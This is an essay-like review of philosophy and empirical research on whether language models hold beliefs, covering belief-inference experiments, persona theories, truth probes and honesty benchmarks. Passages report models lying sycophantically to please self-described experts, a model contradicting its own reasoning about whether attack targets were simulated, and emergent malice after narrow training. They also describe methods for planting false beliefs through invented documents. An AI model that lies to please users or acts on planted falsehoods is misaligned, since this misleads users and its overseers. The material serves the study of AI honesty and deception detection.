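The cases came from three domains. In the first, the model received a short profile of a patient from a US health survey, including details like age, smoking and daily salt intake, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model saw what one innocent player could see, and the unknown was whether a particular other player was a werewolf. The third used descriptions of social science experiments, and the unknown was which of two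 groups of participants would score higher on average.

There were 500 cases in each domain, and Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve also specified when to say yes, using three framings at four levels each. At one level, the framings for the kidney cases were:

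- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Assume that missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Consider a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

An agent that cares only about the expected result should say yes to all three if it thinks the probability is above 10%, and no if it thinks the probability is lower.

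Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of a yes depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each prompt has its own *a* and *b*, and *b* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. When *b* is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes as *z* rises. It is equally likely to say either when logit(*z*) = −*a*/*b*. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the answers are assumed to scatter around *z* itself, which ties *z* to the ordinary scale of probabilities.

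Without these restrictions, the test would be worthless. With a complicated enough rule for getting from *z* to the answers, one number could encode any behaviour, since its digits could list the answers. Smolin and Wilder also assume that once *z* is fixed, nothing else links a model's answers to each other. If another hidden factor did, the predictions would be less accurate.

They estimated the *a*s and *b*s on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they worked out *z* from the model's decisions and used it to predict what the model would say about the probability. They then did the reverse, working out *z* from what the model said about the probability and using it to predict the model's decisions.

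### A case with invented numbers

Suppose *b* is 3 for every screening prompt. For the prompt with a 10% threshold, *a* is 6.6, so the model switches at logit(*z*) = −2.2, where *z* is about 10%. For the prompt with a threshold of a third, *a* is 2.1, so the model switches when *z* is about 33%. In both cases, the model switches at about the threshold stated in the prompt.

It now recommends screening a new patient at the 10% threshold but not at the 33% one. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that *z* can only be 5%, 20% or 50%, with equal probability beforehand. If *z* is 20%, its logit is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The logit for a yes at the 10% threshold is then 6.6 − 3 × 1.39 = 2.43, which corresponds to a 92% chance. The other entries come from the same formula.

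| Degree of belief *z* | Chance of yes at 10% | Chance of yes at 33% | Chance of the two answers it gave | Probability of this *z* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 92% | 11% | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 89% | 11% | 11% |

The model's degree of belief is most likely 20%. Averaging over all three values, we should expect it to put the probability of kidney disease at about 22% if asked. We can also predict its response to a bet that gains 19 points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, which is worth taking if the probability of disease is above 5%. If the model handles bets as it handles thresholds, *a* is 8.8 for this prompt, and the model has about a 94% chance of accepting.

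If the model instead put the probability at 70%, no single degree of belief would fit both that answer and its refusal to screen the patient at the 33% threshold. A model with a *z* of 70% would have had only about a 1% chance of refusing. One such mismatch could be an accident, but a model that regularly produced them would have no meaningful *z*.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and used two measures of how well the answers could be predicted. Among pairs of cases that a model answered differently, concordance is the share that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For the capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² about 60% to 90%. The weaker models scored much lower. Their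 chance of saying yes still rose with *z*, but slowly and noisily, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a single value of *z*.

The weaker models may look better than they should. Smolin and Wilder left out any case where a program could not read every one of a model's 16 answers, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

They also tried explaining the answers with two hidden numbers or a more flexible curve, but neither noticeably improved the predictions. Another check tested whether the models used information missing from *z*. If they used a lot of it, a decision to screen a patient would be evidence of disease even to someone who already knew *z*. Capable models used little such information.

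A short program, as simple as a thermostat, could do quite well on part of this. It could calculate a patient's risk from age and weight, print it on request and compare it with whatever threshold the prompt gives. Its answers about kidneys would fit a single number perfectly, and we could explain them without mentioning belief. But the program could not play Werewolf, and Smolin and Wilder's results on transfer concern this kind of breadth.

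For these results, Smolin and Wilder used one *a* and one *b* for all the decisions that came with a threshold, odds or costs, and measured *z* relative to the threshold the prompt implied. They fitted the rule on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with the three domains, and then tested it on a new framing and a new domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the decisions almost perfectly and R² stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy. The results were similar when they inferred *z* from stated probabilities instead of decisions, except that R² was lower when the new domain was Werewolf.

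A rule learned from decisions about patients and survey experiments also predicts how a capable model will vote in a party game. This comes close to meeting the unity condition. The votes and the medical recommendations share no subject matter and few words, but they are related in the way we would expect if the model had an estimate and acted on it. This may be because every prompt included an instruction to give reasoning first, so the model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. An interpretationist can accept that as one way of acting on a belief, but we can't tell from the experiment how coherent the models would be if they had to answer immediately.

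Smolin and Wilder also found that asking a model directly for a probability is usually enough to measure its belief. For the best models, the answer to the single prompt for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weak models had less of a belief to measure, and their stated probabilities were a worse guide to it. This gives some support to tests that elicit beliefs by direct questions, as MASK does. But none of Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave the model a reason to misreport what it thought, so it remains open how well stated probabilities measure belief when a model has such a reason.

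### Framing effects and contradictions

Several earlier studies had found models inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder cite Binz and Schulz (2023) and Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), who found that models could be led into contradictory choices when the same problem was presented differently. They also cite Pal and colleagues (2025), who found that models' actions did not match their stated confidence, and other studies in which models' probabilities broke the rules of probability. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, were tentative about whether chatbots have beliefs, partly because of this kind of inconsistency. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, it may have no stable state that could be called a belief.

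People are inconsistent in all these ways too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Someone may think a horse has a 60% chance of winning and still turn down a good bet on it because she dislikes gambling. Her refusal would be hard to reconcile with her estimate if she cared only about expected winnings, but a friend who knows her habits can predict it.

The same is true of some of the weaker models. Their switching points differed between framings that should have been equivalent, and they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. Yet within each framing, their answers rose and fell with the same hidden number. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. In the strongest models, the framing effects largely disappeared.

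That is a generous reading of the weaker models. The definition requires that the system be predictable *as a rational agent*, and an observer who has to learn a separate switching point for every way of asking is relying less on the system's rationality than on a list of its habits. The transfer results are a fairer test because the observer can't use such a list, and the weaker models do badly on them. The earlier doubts still seem right for those models, but they seem outdated for capable ones, at least on problems like these.

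Keeling and Street (2025), as reported by Millière and Buckner, argue that every usual way of measuring a model's confidence is unreliable. If we ask the model how confident it is, the number it outputs depends partly on chance. If we count how often it repeats an answer, the result depends on settings that the user controls. Token probabilities are probabilities of words, and it is unclear how to turn them into confidence in what the words mean. Smolin and Wilder avoid some of these problems by treating each answer as a noisy sign of the belief rather than as the belief itself. Any single measure may be unreliable, but if many different ones rise and fall together, they are probably tracking something real.

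Their evidence covers only a small part of what models do. Each question had two possible answers and needed one decision, and Smolin and Wilder say that longer tasks remain to be studied. In most of the decisions, the prompt also gave the model its goal, so the experiment provides much less evidence about desires than about beliefs. They add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything, and that models may form their beliefs, if they are beliefs, quite differently from people.

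### A machine that looks up its answers

A sceptic about this view might have in mind a machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose that programmers write down and store every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever somebody types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It could discuss the weather or a patient's kidneys as well as an intelligent person could, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence because it only looks things up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he argues more generally that intelligence depends on the processing behind behaviour, which could differ between two systems even if they were alike in everything they do and would do.

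Block's argument was about intelligence, but it also applies to belief. The machine would get excellent scores from Smolin and Wilder if its programmers had been consistent. An interpretationist seems forced to say that the machine believes the patient is probably healthy, although the only thing in it about this patient is a line of text that somebody wrote in advance.

Language models are not such machines. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. No one could build such a machine anyway, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, that would leave 10⁸², more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. An interpretationist can therefore reply that anything in the actual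 world that behaves this well across so many new situations must be doing more than looking up answers, so good behaviour is strong evidence of good processing.

This reply works for practical purposes, but it concedes Block's point in principle. If behaviour is evidence of the right processing, then belief depends on the processing, and interpretationism was supposed to be a view about what belief *is*. An interpretationist who wants to keep the whole view has to address the imaginary machine itself.

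One could reply that Block's machine does have beliefs, and that our intuitions about impossibly large machines are weak evidence. One could also deny that it behaves like a believer. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a similar argument about intelligence, claiming that the machine lacks it because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. This reply has some merit, since a person who says that a patient needs a test may also book one, and will be surprised if the result is negative. A machine that only converses does neither. But Block could give the machine arms, a camera and a still larger table, and the same disagreement would arise.

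The first option is more consistent, but it makes belief amount to less than most people think it does. People who reject it will want to know what happens inside a model before they say that it believes anything. The imaginary machine makes no difference to predictions about what existing models will do.

### Whose belief is it?

Someone might agree that belief predicts what a chatbot says and still ask what has the belief. The same network may be talking to thousands of people at once, as a cheerful tutor in one conversation and a gloomy detective in another. No single set of beliefs would predict what it says in all of them.

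One response is that a bare model is a simulator. The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed this in 2022, and Shanahan and two colleagues developed a similar view in 2023. The network continues a doctor's letter as a doctor might, and it continues a conspiracy theorist's diary with a conspiracy theory. On this view, each character has beliefs that help predict its own text, but the network itself holds none of those beliefs. The network resembles a novelist, except that we can find out what a novelist thinks from her life outside the novel, and a bare model has nothing outside its characters.

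Beckmann and Butlin (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026) think this reading underestimates how stable some characters are. Developers train dialogue systems to play one character, the helpful assistant, nearly all the time. Other characters can also appear unprompted. When researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it became malicious on unrelated subjects too, and named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin call such a stable and recognisable set of dispositions a persona, and distinguish it from a role, such as Charles Darwin, which an assistant can play while remaining an assistant.

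David Chalmers gives a different answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to avoid taking sides on whether models have real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the corresponding belief. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to something that exists for the length of a conversation and is held together by its memory, rather than to the hardware or the network. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine also serves other people. The network is also a poor candidate, because it behaves so differently in different conversations and doesn't change when a user tells it something.

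Beckmann and Butlin mostly agree with Chalmers, except about conversations in which the company switches from one network to another halfway through. Chalmers holds that the user is still talking to the same thing. Beckmann and Butlin think that the new network brings a new mind, because it has to read the conversation from the beginning and form its own internal states. In their example, Claude was writing a rhyme and had planned to end a line with "rabbit" before it wrote the line's first word. A network that took over after "His hunger" would receive those two words but not the plan.

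Beckmann and Butlin also argue that a conversation may contain more than one mind. The open model Qwen 3 32B stopped behaving like an assistant and began to describe itself as conscious during a conversation that gradually encouraged it to talk about its own experience. Asked ten times who it was, it answered each time that it was a "ghost in the machine". They then moved the stored internal states from its earlier replies slightly towards the assistant, without changing the text of the conversation. Asked again ten times, it answered each time that it was a language model. If the ghost and the assistant can be expected to describe themselves differently, knowing which one is speaking helps predict the answer, which gives an interpretationist a reason to attribute separate beliefs to them.

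Each conversation might have its own assistant, or one assistant might take part in all the conversations the network is having as that persona. In the second case, the assistant could believe contradictory things at the same time if two users told it different news. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is strained, because a person can usually remember what she used to think, while the assistant in one conversation has no access to the other conversation.

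Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question with a method they call branching. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about 30 cases in each domain without giving a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each piece. The piece of reasoning that came before the question typically accounted for about half of the variation between answers to the same case. For example, one piece might lead to answers around 30% and another to answers around 60%. If beliefs belonged entirely to the network, it would not matter which piece came first.

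They then gave the models all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. A belief inferred from one branch predicted other answers in that branch better than answers in a different branch, sometimes much better, but it usually had some predictive value in other branches too. The network seems to supply an initial leaning, which the conversation can change. The main experiment supports this. Each of the 16 prompts began a new conversation with its own reasoning, and one number still connected the capable models' answers, because differences between cases were much larger than differences between conversations about the same case. So there is no single correct level at which to look for beliefs. An observer who wants to predict how a model will assess patients in general can assign beliefs to the network, but one who has read a particular conversation should take that conversation into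 account.

### What this does to an honesty score

MASK takes the belief from one conversation and the statement from another, so what its score means depends on whether the same entity holds the belief and makes the statement. In the earlier worked example, a model contradicted its elicited belief on 35 of 100 questions and got an honesty score of 65.

If the beliefs belong to the network, the score of 65 still measures its honesty, because the same network gave both answers. On the simulator reading, the score measures only how often a helpful assistant and a character under pressure agree, not how honest the network is.

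If beliefs belong to conversations, MASK compares what one speaker said with what another believed. The tester should instead question the speaker that made the statement, for example by saving the conversation just before the statement, branching it as Smolin and Wilder did, and asking the plain question there. Suppose that on 12 of the 35 questions, the model then gives the same answer as it gave under pressure, and that nothing changes on the other 65. Those 12 statements now match the speaker's belief, and the score rises to 77. But it is hard to question that speaker neutrally, because the pressure is still in the text and the answer to the plain question may be part of the same lie.

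Which conversation is tested matters less for plain facts than for judgements that a model reaches by reasoning about the case. In nearly every conversation, a capable model will have the information that no zoo has living mammoths, so testing a different conversation does no harm. But Smolin and Wilder found that conversations diverge when the model has to reason its way to a judgement.

If beliefs belong to personas, the tester has to know which persona was speaking. Suppose that on 10 of the 35 questions, the prompt had turned the assistant into a different persona. Those questions don't measure the assistant's honesty, and without them, the score is 65 out of 90, or 72%. If there is a single assistant across all conversations, the other 90 comparisons are legitimate, and this is probably the best defence of MASK's method. The tester also has to distinguish a new persona from a role the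 assistant is playing. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models playing historical figures kept most of their internal representation of what is true, while models that had become malicious in the way described above changed more deeply. A model told to be a press officer in MASK is therefore more likely to be an assistant playing a role than a new persona with its own beliefs, and its false press statement still counts against the assistant. xAI's revised grading excuses obvious role-play, so it would not count some of these statements against the assistant.

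Whether beliefs belong to the network or to each conversation also affects how to describe Claude Mythos 5. During attacks, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it often said otherwise when researchers asked it directly. If the network holds the beliefs, the model contradicted itself, and its reasoning looks like an excuse. But if each conversation has its own beliefs, the model may have believed during the attacks that its targets were simulated.

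## The view that belief must be found inside the model

Representationalists can explain why Block's lookup machine believes nothing about a patient, however sensibly it discusses the patient's health. On their view, a belief is an internal state that has the right content and plays the right role in producing behaviour. The machine stores a suitable reply for every occasion, but no state inside it both represents the patient's health and helps produce all its replies on that subject.

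Representationalists, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, held that a belief is a state inside the believer and that behaviour is only evidence of it. Suppose two chatbots recommend the same tests for the same patients. One estimates each patient's risk and uses that estimate in every answer. The other follows a separate rule for each kind of question, and the rules happen to agree. If an observer can predict both equally well, an interpretationist has to say that both have beliefs about the risk. A representationalist would say this only of the first, and would have to look inside the chatbots to find out which one that was. Smolin and Wilder found that one number predicts a capable model's answers to many prompts. This gives representationalists a reason to look for a matching state inside the model, but does not show that there is one.

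Looking inside is much easier with a model than with a person. Researchers can record every activation (each number the network computes while processing a text), change some of them, and run the same text again. But some of the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. For example, economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model cannot receive the money, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

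### Do models represent anything?

A belief that a patient is healthy has to be *about* the patient, so representationalists need an account of what makes an internal state about anything. Goldstein and Levinstein drew five conditions from the accounts philosophers have proposed, and argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the rules or the board.

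One condition for an internal state to count as a belief is that it carries information about something, as smoke does about fire. Researchers trained a separate program to work out from Othello-GPT's activations whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong 1.7% of the time.

Fodor also required the state to have effects. The program might have found the list of moves in the activations and computed the board from it, using rules that Othello-GPT never learned. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations that seemed to represent a particular square. Othello-GPT then changed its predictions to match the altered board, so it had been using those activations.

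Fodor also held that the states should interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. The evidence that models meet this condition is more mixed. Othello-GPT played equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games. But Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge research suggesting that it chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles. They also mention the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" fails to conclude that B is A.

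Other philosophers require the internal states to share the structure of what they represent, as a map does. GPT-3, which had only processed text, learned from a few examples to match names of reds with numerical colour codes, and could then match names of blues with their codes. That would be hard to do without some internal arrangement of the colours.

The remaining condition is about how the state arose. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and they have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies. Training similarly keeps the weights that improve a model's predictions. Natural selection works on random mutations while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this difference matters.

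They make a good case that models represent things, though they concede that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree. Believing something takes more than representing it. Someone who denies that the patient is healthy has to represent the patient being healthy to deny it. A model that believes the patient is healthy must also treat this as true and act accordingly.

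### Do models have the right dispositions to act?

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident about action. In favour of belief, they cite programming agents that break a large task into steps, run tests, and change their plans when a test fails. Against it, they note that the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce competing tendencies rather than coherent desires.

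The point about users is not very troubling, because an employee who gets her tasks from a manager still has beliefs about those tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that models respond inconsistently to small changes in a prompt.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model could have beliefs and still give inconsistent answers. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users without changing its beliefs. On the second explanation, inconsistent answers are evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. But then almost any behaviour is compatible with stable beliefs, and we could only find out whether the model has them by examining its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, though they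 expect it to be easier for representationalists to settle than for interpretationists, because researchers have such complete access to what happens inside models.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model usually use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some property from the model's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build one that reads truth, researchers do the following:

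1. They collect sentences and label each one true or false. "The city of Paris is in France" gets a 1, and "The city of Paris is in Australia" gets a 0.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record its activations at one layer, which is one stage of the network's calculation. They usually record them at the last token, because by then the network has combined information from the whole sentence. The result is a list of numbers, *h*.
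3. They give each sentence a score, σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The number *b* shifts the total up or down, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns it into a score between 0 and 1.
4. An algorithm adjusts *w* and *b* until true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The model itself does not change.
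5. They test the probe on labelled sentences that they held back from the training.

Suppose there were only two activations, and training produced *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5. A sentence with activations (2, −1) gets a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the probe classifies it as true. A sentence with activations (−1, 1) gets a total of −1.5 and a score of 0.18, which the probe classifies as false. Researchers call *w* a "truth direction" because moving the activations in that direction raises the score.

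Real probes use many more activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi worked mainly with a version of Meta's Llama that has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. They trained one probe on 1,116 sentences about the locations of cities and tested it on another 478. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false sentences above true ones gets 0.

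### What went wrong with negation

A probe that passes the held-out test has not simply memorised its training sentences, but it may be detecting something other than truth. The held-out sentences are usually of the same kind as the training sentences, so some other feature may distinguish true sentences from false ones in both sets.

This happened to one of the first truth probes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein later noticed that the data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, even if they had trained the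 probes on some other negated sentences.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models without Supervision* (2022). Their idea was that whatever a model believes, its beliefs should be consistent. If a probe gives a statement the score *p* and its negation the score *q*, then *p* and *q* should add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving everything 0.5, so the method also penalises indecision. The training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

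(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, which is good because lower is better. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. Nobody has to know which statement is true, so one could use the method on whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

But many properties other than truth fit this pattern. In a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, Holmes either lives in Baker Street or does not, so a probe that tracked what is true in the story would do well. A probe that tracked what most people in Western countries believe would also do well. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method, too, gave unreliable results when they rephrased sentences with negations.

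Labels only partly solve the problem of identifying what a probe tracks. Researchers can only label a sentence if its truth is well settled, and most settled truths are also stated in reference books and accepted by educated people. A probe might therefore be tracking truth, what reference books state, or what educated people accept. Popular misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA help separate what is true from what people often say, but sentences that separate truth from what experts say are harder to find.

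### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually matches the facts on subjects where we expect the model to be right | Try the probe on new sentences about settled matters |
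| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and don't depend on wording | Compare the scores for a sentence, its negation and a paraphrase |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | Train the probe on cities and test it on arithmetic |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces its output | Change the state and check whether the output changes to match |

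Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We have to assume that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before we can work out what else she thinks. They also argue that beliefs should help explain why models do so well, and mostly false beliefs would not.

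In an imagined test of use, researchers ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. They find the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift them towards representing the claim as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was relying on those activations.

### How recent probes measure up

Probes are now very accurate on simple facts. Those tested by Poulis and colleagues got almost perfect scores on sentences about where cities are, but did worse on sentences that require some working out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on sentences of this kind had an AUROC of 0.82. On equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, one probe's AUROC was only 0.59. This may not be a failure of accuracy in Herrmann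 and Levinstein's sense, because a person who has just read that equation may have no belief about it until she has done the sum, and the same may be true of a small model that has had no chance to write out its working. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether their models could answer these questions, and the largest had only about nine billion weights.

They also found a likely reason for the trouble with negation. Probes trained on positive sentences about cities were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. We would expect this if the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, since "Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France belong together. By the middle layers, the probes handled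 both kinds of sentence. A probe can therefore look incoherent because researchers used the wrong layer.

Poulis and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), found that truth probes also generalised well to simple logical combinations of sentences. But that study counted a probe as successful on sentences joined by "and" or "or" if its AUROC was above 0.5, which means only that it did better than guessing.

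A stricter kind of coherence requires a model's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derived probabilities from probes and found little exact coherence of the kind it tested. This does not rule out belief in models any more than it does in people. A measure can also overstate coherence. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), which is about models' outputs rather than their activations, measures how far the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to more than 1. If a model gives them 0.7 and 0.6, the violation is 0.3. A model that gives both 0.1 has no violation, but only because it assigns so little probability to either.

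Probes have the most trouble with uniformity. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on what the researchers call sycophantic lying. To produce examples, they asked a model a science question and recorded its answer, then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie.

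In some of these cases, the model may have changed its mind rather than lied. A student who hears that someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with her may change her mind too, and her new answer isn't a lie. If the model did change its mind, a probe that read its belief should find that the belief matches the new answer. We can't tell from the experiment how often this happened, because its measure of what the model believed when it gave the second answer is the first answer.

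When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on each of them. They conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which training on a single subject may fail to find. But Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity so that we can read beliefs on subjects where we have no labels. A probe that can detect sycophancy only after training on examples of sycophancy doesn't let us do that. Training a chatbot to please users seems to make the problem worse. With the largest Llama model they tested, factual probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model and 0.62 in the chatbot version.

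The wording of the prompt matters too. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences alone and on the same sentences preceded by "Is the following correct?", and the probes often did much worse when tested with the other prompt. The two truth directions were also almost at a right angle, but this is weaker evidence of a problem because angles can be misleading here. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary measure of the angle between two probes accounted for only 56% of the variation in how well one did on the other's data, while a measure that ignored directions in which the activations hardly vary accounted for 98%.

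Models that play characters pose a further difficulty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. This is a serious failure if a probe is meant to detect falsehoods. If it is meant to detect beliefs, we first need to know whose beliefs it should detect. Someone who thinks a character can have its own beliefs might expect a good probe to track those, while someone who thinks the assistant is only acting would expect the probe to track the assistant's beliefs.

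The hardest standard to test is use, meaning whether the model relies on its representation of truth when it answers. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along various truth directions as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Shifting along directions specific to one subject improved this ratio slightly, multiplying it by about 1.05 on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered it slightly, multiplying it by about 0.93.

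The direction that best meets the standard of uniformity does badly on the standard of use. Ying and colleagues suggest that this general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that a probe can find the mixture even though the model doesn't rely on it. They also offer a less damaging explanation, that the general direction includes information about sycophancy that doesn't help with factual questions. If the first explanation is right, a representationalist should not call the general direction a belief, however well it predicts which sentences are true.

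### Training false beliefs into a model

Most of these tests cannot distinguish a probe that tracks the model's beliefs from one that tracks the facts, because the sentences a capable model should believe are also true. To tell the two apart, researchers need a model that believes something false. *Believe It or Not* describes an attempt to produce one by training models on invented documents.

The researchers used 24 false claims, usually training one at a time into a large Llama model. Some were obviously false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle and technical, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were invented news events, dated before or after the end of the model's training data. For each claim, the researchers described in detail a world where it was true, and had a language model write news articles,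 textbooks and other documents from that world. They then trained the Llama model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried putting the claim into a persuasive prompt and editing the weights that seemed to store the original fact.

One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model applied this claim, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and skipped unclear answers. The models trained on documents usually applied the false claims, except for the egregious ones, and so did the prompted models. Editing the weights worked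 poorly. In one case, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The researchers challenged both the prompted models and the document-trained models by telling them that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the false claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test, a document-trained Qwen model reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before it answered, and none of the methods used to lengthen its reasoning consistently weakened its false beliefs.

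Some of the beliefs appeared in some tasks but not in others. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as the error. We would be puzzled by a person who did this, and might say that she half believed the law.

Finally, the researchers trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For most of the claims that weren't egregious, the probe classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. This is probably the best evidence that truth probes detect something about the model, since a probe that tracked the facts would have classified the claims as false.

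But the probe gave much the same result for the prompted models, which often abandoned the claims as soon as someone challenged them. So it doesn't seem to distinguish what a model firmly believes from what it accepts for the length of a conversation. That would be a problem for a test like MASK, whose pressure prompts also give the model a reason to go along with a falsehood temporarily.

The researchers also tested whether any linear probe could tell the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They trained 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and added 20 ordinary facts. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before. The differences the probes found were not necessarily signs of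 disbelief. The invented documents contained more words about surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe responded partly to how normal a claim was.

Of the four standards, the questions about ovens and bakeries test coherence, because they check whether the model draws the consequences of a claim. The answers also give indirect evidence of use, but to show use directly, researchers would have to change the state that the probe reads and find that the oven software then contains a different temperature. The probe tests uniformity, because it learned from general knowledge and then worked on new subjects.

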